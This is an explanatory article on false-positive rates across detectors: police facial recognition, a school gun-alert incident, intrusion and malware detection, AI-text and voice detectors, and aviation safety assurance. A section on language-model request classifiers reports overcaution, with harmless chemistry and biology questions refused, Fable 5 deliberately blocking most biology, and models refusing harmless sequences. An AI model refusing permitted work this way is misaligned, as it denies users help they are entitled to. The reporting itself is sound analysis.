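The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published by the government that December, describes the test of an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false-positive rates in the table are per search, not per comparison.

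| Threshold | True match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

With the threshold set at 0.80 for everyone, the false-positive rate for white subjects was about a hundredth of the rate for Asian and Black subjects. The overall rate of 2.7% is far from the rate for any of the three groups. The 5.5% rate for Black subjects also averages two very different rates, 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

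The exact ratio between the rates for Black and white subjects is uncertain, because the standard error for white subjects is as large as their rate, as it would be if the whole group had produced a single false match. A single false match is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.22%, which would make the rate for Black subjects 25 times as high instead of about 140 times. The rates clearly differ, though, since equal rates would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

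The gap also widens as the threshold rises. The rate for Black subjects was about 4 times that for white subjects at 0.70 and 10 times at 0.75. Iris codes showed the same pattern, in which a small difference between two populations grows in the tail. Using a separate threshold for each group could equalize the rates. Black subjects would need a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 to match the 2.4% rate for white subjects at 0.75. But the police would then have to classify an unknown person by ethnicity before searching for them.

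At 0.90 the test produced no false positives in any group, but the algorithm missed more people, and its miss rate also differed by group. It found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91.3% of the white subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects.

None of the 3,914 searches at 0.90 produced a false positive. If the searches had been independent, this would put the rate below 0.08% with 95% confidence, but each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. At 0.80, the laboratory's standard error on the overall rate is about twice what independent searches would give, so the 3,914 searches carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the same holds at 0.90, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.3%. The national database is about 106 times as large as the test database, and the formula for independent comparisons raises that limit to 27%. The true rate may be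 far lower, but the test cannot establish that.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the search image. The laboratory estimated whose photographs would come up falsely if the people searched for matched the demographic mix of police arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the candidates. The calculation assumed a database with equal numbers from each group, so the shares in real searches will differ.

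### The setting the police use

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

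The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing candidates were the right people. In the laboratory, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Either most of the lost candidates were wrong, or police pictures score much lower than the laboratory's clear portraits, in which case the higher threshold did hide real suspects. Both are probably partly true. Records of the outcomes could settle the question, but Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how well the searches worked.

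The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. However, the Home Office says in its summary that the police's setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that rate, and at those thresholds at least 2.7% of searches for absent people returned a false match.

Officials reply that decisions are not left to the algorithm. A trained operator and an investigator must both check each candidate visually and look for other evidence before acting. Police forces have reissued their training and guidance. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data-protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology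 report*, 2025).

The government has also bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that this algorithm was highly accurate in testing at settings with "no significant demographic variation", but gives no rates. Without the rates and the number of searches, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm treats groups equally or the test was too small to reveal a difference. At a setting of 0.85, the old algorithm had a false-positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white men, but there were too few false matches for the laboratory to call the variation in false positives significant.

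### What the inspectors found

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published its review of these searches. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* makes 16 recommendations and warns that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, leading to "inappropriate investigative action".

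National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. LBC reports that only two forces had audited the correct number, while seven had not appointed an auditor and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none.

It is unclear whether the bias has led to wrongful arrests. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, cites two people it considers wrongly arrested after facial recognition: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London, who ended up in court. Because records are so poor, the absence of reports from forces is weak evidence that wrongful arrests are rare.

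### Live cameras in Western Australia

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. The list is far shorter than a national database, so each face has fewer chances of a false match. Live cameras in London still wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who told reporters that police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

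The Western Australia Police Force tried live facial recognition for just over four months in 2026, with cameras on or near a marked vehicle at 43 locations. According to the final figures in the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Officers made 122 arrests and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders.

The nine errors can look negligible or noticeable, depending on the denominator:

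- 9 wrong alerts among 1,380,882 faces is 0.00065%, or one in about 153,000.
- 9 wrong alerts among 292 alerts is 3.1%, or one in 32.

The force publishes the 0.00065% as a sign of "a high level of system accuracy". It is close to a false-positive rate, since nearly everyone who walked past was not on the list, so it is a rough measure of how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. For an officer about to stop someone, the relevant figure is the 3.1%.

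The share of wrong alerts depends on how many listed people walk past. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, less than a third as many per face as in the whole trial. If the false-positive rate per face was the same as in the whole trial, about 1.5 of the 15 alerts, or one in ten, would have been wrong. That rate is also uncertain, because the trial had only nine errors. Even if every face counts as independent, nine errors are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 335,000 to 1 in 81,000.

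British deployments have had similar results, as far as their size can show. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that police in Essex recorded one false match in 383,000 scans, using a different supplier's system. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that immigration officials at the port of Holyhead had none in about 7,500 faces, using lists of up to 4,868 people. By the 3/n rule, the Holyhead result only shows that the rate was below 0.04%. That limit meets the trial's target of 0.1% but is about 60 times the Australian rate.

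The chance of a false match rises with the number of photographs each face is compared against, so a low rate per face on a watchlist does not imply a low rate in a search of a national database. If the Australian list had held 5,000 photographs, one false alert in 153,000 faces would mean about 1.3 false matches per billion comparisons. The same algorithm and threshold would give a false match in about 2.4% of searches against 19 million photographs.

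All these counts come from the police or the government. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, objects that the public has no audited data from live police use, so the real error rates remain uncertain. The Australian figures also omit people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert. A high threshold could produce just as few false alerts while missing most of the people the police wanted, so the figures are not enough to judge how good the detector is overall.

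### A false gun alert at Kenwood High School

The gun detector in Baltimore County, Maryland, comes from a company called Omnilert. On October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. He and three friends were waiting for a ride home after football practice. The complaint that the four students later filed, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) together give this sequence:

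1. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at the image, approved the alert and forwarded it. The district received it at 7:04 p.m.
2. Two district safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the alert and canceled it within two minutes.
3. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who contacted the local police.
4. Officers arrived at 7:23. Many had their guns drawn. They ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

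Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, and that the principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture. Zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds, but the students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode it.

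Explanations of the software's mistake also differ. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. More pictures of shiny bags in the training data might help if the company is right, but if the inspector general is, a student holding a phone or a water bottle could cause the same alarm.

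A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, as WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports. Staff moved students while officers searched the building, and nobody found a weapon.

### Were 99% of the alerts false?

The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false is based on the inspector general's report, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The Banner's account of the same investigation says that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required alerting the police. An alert that needs no police response isn't necessarily false, because the software could have correctly detected a police officer's holstered pistol. Most of the alerts were probably still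 false, but the exact share is unknown.

Because guns are so rare in schools, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce such a high share of false alerts. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If the software checks one frame per second from each of the district's cameras, that would be roughly one false positive per 68 million frames. The software's own rate must be higher if Omnilert's staff discard some alerts before the district receives them.

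The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and does not use a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is based on the software's design, not on measured false-positive rates. A network can have different false-positive rates for different groups without receiving race as an input, for example if objects are harder to distinguish against darker skin. Testing this would require comparing each group's false alerts with the time its students spend in front of the cameras.

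### The replies and the lawsuit

In October 2025 Omnilert said that its software had "operated as designed" by sending a possible threat to people for review, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". The district later retrained administrators and its police partners and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and holding training twice a year.

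The four students sued on November 17, 2026. They accuse the company, the county, the school board and several officials of violating their constitutional rights, and allege negligence and false arrest. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. Omnilert apologized for the students' fear and said that what they went through "should not have happened", but added that human review had worked within about two minutes and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment to WMAR-2 News. No court has ruled on the allegations.

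Omnilert defends frequent false alerts by saying that missing a real gun would be the worst possible outcome. That justifies a low threshold if each false alert takes only a minute of a reviewer's time, which was not the case at Kenwood. A low threshold also doesn't help detect guns that are out of the camera's view. In January 2025 the same software raised no alert before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville because, according to the company, the gun was not visible to the camera.

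## What rates do detectors of attacks, malware and machine-made content show?

People have used software to detect break-ins on computer networks since about 1980, long before they used it to detect guns in camera footage. Nearly all network activity is harmless, as is nearly everything a camera records in a school corridor, but networks produce far more data, and an attack may leave only a few lines in a log.

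### Intrusion detection

A signature detector looks for patterns that experts have recorded from known attacks. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual, so it might catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses a hypothetical example to show how low the false-positive rate would have to be for either kind of detector to be useful. A small site with a few dozen computers writes a million log records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. The table assumes that the detector catches both.

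| False-positive rate per event | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

If the detector caught only 70% of attacks, the first figure would still be 58%. Axelsson assumed that a lone security officer could cope if half the alarms were false. He thought even this was optimistic, because studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm long before that point. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more logs while attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

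The calculation assumes that an attack affects a single event. It applies less well to an anomaly detector for stolen accounts, because a thief may behave unlike the owner over hundreds of events, giving the detector many chances to flag the account.

Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used learned anomaly detectors outside the laboratory. They argued that machine learning is good at recognizing things similar to its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognize what it has never seen. That works only if the training data cover everything normal, which they called the closed-world assumption, and ordinary network traffic is far too varied for any training set to cover. False alarms also take up analysts' time, and analysts can't work out what is wrong just from an alert that traffic is unusual. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection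 Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still treats both problems as unsolved in traditional detectors, and as a reason to try language models instead.

Recent learned detectors can have low false-positive rates on a particular recording of network traffic. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a detector for organizations with little money for security. On a recording of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), it caught all 646 attack events and raised 2 false alarms on 12,077 harmless ones, a rate of 0.017%. With only two false alarms, the true rate for such traffic could be from 0.002% to 0.06%. Both false alarms came from network messages produced by the researchers' virtual machines. According to the paper, these alarms should disappear on ordinary hardware, but it does not test this.

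On that recording, 99.7% of alarms were correct, but attacks made up 5% of the events. At Axelsson's base rate of 2 in 100,000, about 11% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The false-positive rate may also differ on other traffic. On a second recording, the detector's fast first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 6.61%, although according to the paper, a later stage cuts false positives about 500-fold.

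A detector can also have a low false-positive rate because it rarely raises alerts. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) compared Suricata, a widely used signature detector, with a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees. On one labeled recording, Suricata found 61 of 105 attacks and raised 97 false alarms. The random forest raised one alert, which was correct, and missed the other 104 attacks. It raised no alerts in five further one-minute sessions. The paper attributes the lack of alerts to differences between the random forest's benchmark training data and the traffic it analyzed in use.

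Suricata's average false-positive rate in those five sessions was 21%, yet its average precision was 99.6%. Both figures can be correct only if roughly 98% of what it examined was part of an attack. At Axelsson's base rate, only about one alarm in 12,000 would indicate a real attack. Suricata does not learn from data, so high false-positive rates are not unique to machine learning.

### Malware that changes over time

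A malware classifier gives each program file a score, and its maker usually sets the alarm threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate on a collection of clean files. One standard test is EMBER, which Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth published in 2018. Their baseline model, built from decision trees, caught about 93% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test set contained 100,000 clean files, so that rate corresponds to about 100 false alarms, enough for a fairly precise estimate. But they set the threshold using the test results, so the figure does not show whether a threshold chosen in one month would give the same false-positive rate in the next.

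Clean software changes constantly as developers adopt new compilers, installers and ways of compressing programs. Suppose a company sets its classifier's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and then 1% of clean files start using a new installer. If the classifier flags a fifth of those files, the overall false-positive rate triples to 0.3% with no change to the classifier or its threshold. Attackers also change their malware, often to avoid detection, so the detection rate tends to fall at the same time.

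Many published tests hid these changes by splitting files into training and test sets at random, so a classifier could learn from programs newer than the ones it was tested on. In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues used about 129,000 Android apps from three years to show that such tests greatly overstate performance. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision and the detection rate, with 1 being perfect. Published classifiers had scored up to 0.99, but they scored much lower when all the training apps were older than the test apps.

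Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 does not separate false alarms from misses, but they also reported both for classifiers that were regularly retrained on a selection of new apps labeled by analysts. The best earlier method had a false-positive rate of 0.86% and missed 14% of malware, while their own had a rate of 0.48% and missed 9%. Regular retraining helps a lot, but an app store that checked a million clean apps at the 0.48% rate would still get 4,800 false alarms.

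A false-positive rate per file can also understate the damage, because one file may be on millions of computers. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update wrongly flagged a core Windows file as malware, and computers in many organizations stopped working properly. The error came from a signature, not a learned model, and it would have counted as one false positive in a test on a million different files.

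### Machine-written text

The base rate is usually much higher for detectors of AI-written text. If one essay in five is machine-written and a detector catches 90% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 96% of its flags are correct. But the false-positive rate depends on who wrote the text.

Many early detectors of machine-written text measured how predictable the words were to a language model, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61.3% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, which probably explains much of the gap. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the exam essays' vocabulary,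 the average false-positive rate dropped to 11.6%.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a detector of machine-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, claimed a false-positive rate below 1% for documents in which it judged more than 20% of the text to be machine-written. Vanderbilt University turned Turnitin's detector off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% rate could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

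Newer detectors have done far better. In 2024, Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced Binoculars, which compares how unlikely a text is under one language model with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first. This partly corrects for text that is predictable because of its subject or prompt. They reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

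The strongest independent result comes from Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, who compared four detectors of machine-written text in 2025. Their human texts included news articles, novels, reviews and résumés. They measured how many machine-written texts each detector caught with its false-positive rate capped at 0.5%. Pangram, a commercial detector, was the only one to meet that limit without losing accuracy, and it did well on very short passages.

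Pangram advertises a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about 30,000 independent human-written documents with no false alarms, and Jabarian and Imas used about 2,000. Their test is good evidence for a rate below 0.5%, which would be a great improvement on the detectors of 2023, but it cannot distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 2,000. A school would also want the rate for its own students, since an average over novels and restaurant reviews may not apply to essays by English learners.

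### Genuine voices with a watermark

Detectors of synthetic speech may raise false alarms on genuine recordings that carry an inaudible watermark. Some speech generators add such a watermark to everything they produce, and a detector trained on many of these recordings may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery.

Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, found this in a commercial detector. They added watermarks to 100 genuine recordings of English speech and counted how many the detector called fake:

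| Watermark added | Genuine recordings called fake |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| PerTh | 13% |
| SilentCipher | 10% |
| AudioSeal | 7% |
| WavMark | 0% |
| All four | 8% |

With 100 recordings, most of these differences are too small to interpret, and even the 13% is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 21%. But there is a good explanation for PerTh's effect. The vendor, which the paper does not name, confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech from generators that add PerTh by default. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, the company behind PerTh.)

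A controlled experiment by Müller and Debus gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a detector on the same public collection of real and fake speech, but for one copy they added PerTh to every fake recording and left the real speech unchanged. They then tested both copies on a separate set of 71,237 recordings.

| Training data | Watermarked genuine speech called fake | Fakes without a watermark missed |
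|---|---|---|
| No watermarks | 0.3% | 37% |
| Watermark on fakes only | 58% | 80% |

An ordinary benchmark would have hidden the problem. When all the fakes in the test carried the watermark and none of the genuine speech did, the second detector told them apart by recognizing the watermark. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common, was only 0.7%, against 10.7% for the first detector.

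The commercial detector, by contrast, still caught nearly all unwatermarked fakes, probably because it had also learned real signs of synthesis from its larger training set. Its reliance on the watermark therefore mainly harmed genuine speakers.

Müller and Debus also found a simple remedy. They trained a detector on two copies of the collection, one without watermarks and one with PerTh on every recording, real or fake. The watermark then carried no information about which recordings were fake, and adding it to genuine speech changed the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. The remedy works for a watermark the developer knows about. An earlier shortcut was the length of the silence before and after the speech, which alone could predict whether a recording was fake with up to 85% accuracy.

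### Requests to language models

AI companies also use classifiers to block requests for help with harmful projects, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Here a false positive is a harmless request that the system refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built such a system. Its researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics and had a language model generate training examples for each.

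The first version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for practical use. The team then wrote a longer list of permitted topics, expanded the training data and reset the thresholds. A version focused on chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

The rate was much higher for chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly refused 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Few people ask such questions, so they hardly affect the average rate.

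In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced refusals further with a two-stage system. The first stage is a classifier that uses very little compute. It monitors the language model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it refuses nothing by itself. The system also scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so a single high score could cut off a long, harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers trained the first stage on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens.

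The system ran on live traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, without affecting users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

The same paper shows that a threshold can carry over well from a test set to live use. For three earlier systems, the researchers aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On live traffic the rates were 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%, all below the target but within a factor of three of it. The steganalysis detectors' rates changed much more on new image collections. The similarity between WildChat and Claude's traffic probably helped, since both consist of ordinary people's questions to a chatbot.

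A company may also choose a high rate. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, a less capable model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is per session, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, which is per query. If every session had 20 queries and the alarms were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries.

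Later changes raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had at first blocked almost all biology questions on purpose, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that the Fable 5.1 classifiers still trigger more often than those of another model, Opus 5.

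Whether a blocked biology question is a false positive depends on the null hypothesis. The August announcement counts the launch classifier's blocks of harmless biology questions as false positives, although the company had intended to block those questions. The Fable 5.1 document counts only blocks of uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under the second definition, a company can lower its false-positive rate by declaring more topics off limits, without answering any more questions.

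The effect on specialists can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests that triggered these safeguards, reports that Fable 5's score on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Models from one company can also differ widely in how often they refuse harmless inputs. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, though they refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%). Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences. These refusals may come from the models' own training rather than from a separate classifier. The paper also shows that a model that refuses a third of harmless requests can still appear to have a low false-positive rate if researchers leave refusals out of the calculation.

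### Live traffic and test sets

Only the request classifiers have rates measured on live traffic. The results for intrusions, malware, text and voices come from datasets that researchers assembled or sessions they set up.

| Detector | Rate | Inputs | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* | 0.017% | One recording | Wrong alarms |
| Android malware, regular retraining | 0.48% | Test set in time order | Wrong alarms |
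| Commercial voice detector, no watermark | 4% | 100 genuine clips | Wrong alarms |
| Request classifier, 2025 | 0.38 points | 5,000 live conversations | Extra refusals |
| Request classifier, 2026 | 0.05% | A month of live queries | All refusals |
| Fable 5 | under 5% | Live sessions | All triggers |

Researchers can count false alarms in a test set because they know which inputs contain the target, but they choose the mix of inputs themselves. Live traffic has the real mix but is rarely labeled. For example, the intrusion study that compared Suricata with a random forest also recorded ordinary traffic from a wireless hotspot, but nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from that recording because it has no labels.

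The number of alarms in live use sets an upper limit on the average false-positive rate, even without labels, because false alarms cannot outnumber all alarms. If at least 99% of queries to Claude are harmless, a refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system wrongly refuses at most 0.051% of harmless queries. This is a strong result for ordinary users, and it requires no assumptions about the classifier. For Fable 5, the same argument gives a limit of about 5% of sessions, which is too high to show how many of the triggers were mistakes.

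## What does safe use require when no rate is guaranteed?

Wrongly refusing a chemistry question usually does the user little harm, but an error by a detector that guides an aircraft or controls a car's brakes can kill people. Regulators had set numerical safety targets for such machines long before deep learning.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's usual target for a critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate this into a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the target excessive.

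The corresponding rate per decision is far lower. If a detector examines ten images a second and any false alarm could bring the aircraft down, its false-positive rate has to be about 3 in 100 trillion images.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing can be much faster for systems that are rarely used. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, one copy would need 16 days on average. Engineers can also run a camera detector through recordings quickly, but they would need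 billions of independent ones.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of operation without failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief also needs evidence. A developer's good record provides some evidence, but not enough. By a similar calculation, if a developer's first ten products all succeeded, the eleventh has a 92% chance of success.

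### When the false alarm is the hazard

Automatic emergency braking shows why a low false-positive rate is itself a safety requirement. A car that brakes hard on an empty motorway may be hit from behind. If the software makes ten decisions a second with a false-positive rate of one in a million, it brakes needlessly once every 28 hours of driving on average. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would brake needlessly 36,000 times a day in total.

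In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints show that some drivers had this problem, but we can't calculate a rate from them, because many drivers never complain and nobody counted the hours driven. NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking included two tests for false alarms, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it passes between two parked cars. These tests can catch two known causes of false alarms, but they don't measure how often a car will brake for no reason on ordinary roads.

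Engineers can also make a system more dangerous by trying to suppress its false alarms. In March 2018 a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds:

1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
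2. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a dangerous situation. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, called action suppression, in which the system checked the hazard and held back from hard braking.
3. With 0.2 seconds left, the pause ended. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.
4. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The car was traveling at about 43 miles per hour, or 63 feet per second. By a rough calculation, full braking from the moment the system identified the danger would have cut the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour.

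Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber was also relying on a human operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. Uber later removed the pause.

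### Learned components in aircraft

The two papers from 1993 are about ordinary software, which airliners depend on. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace the code to written requirements and to review and test it, with more demanding checks where a failure would do more harm. The developers do not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard as giving no guidance on some published methods of predicting reliability, because their results could not be trusted.

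According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a neural network breaks that chain because a designer cannot trace thousands of learned weights to the requirements they are meant to satisfy, so the existing software guidance is inadequate. The roadmap treats networks that keep learning in service as a research topic. For networks that stay fixed after training, every new version has to go through safety assurance again, and developers should start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. The FAA thought that agreed methods for the most critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

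Recent work suggests that this was not too pessimistic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that certification still needs significant advances. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) makes a safety argument for a network that helps line an aircraft up with the runway, at the assurance level for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The argument uses three properties: the requirements describe what is wanted, the system meets them, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the third the hardest to show for AI. A false alarm on an unfamiliar object shows the difficulty, since no requirement mentions the object.

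The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has gone further in drafting rules. It describes four levels of AI, from systems that only process information to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Developers have to declare the conditions in which a system is meant to work, show that it performs well there, and monitor it afterwards. Software tools may not need their own approval if their output is fully and independently checked.

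In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist people or work together with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

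### Confirmation by a second detector

One safeguard is to act only if two detectors agree. If each has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a given harmless image is 1 in a million.

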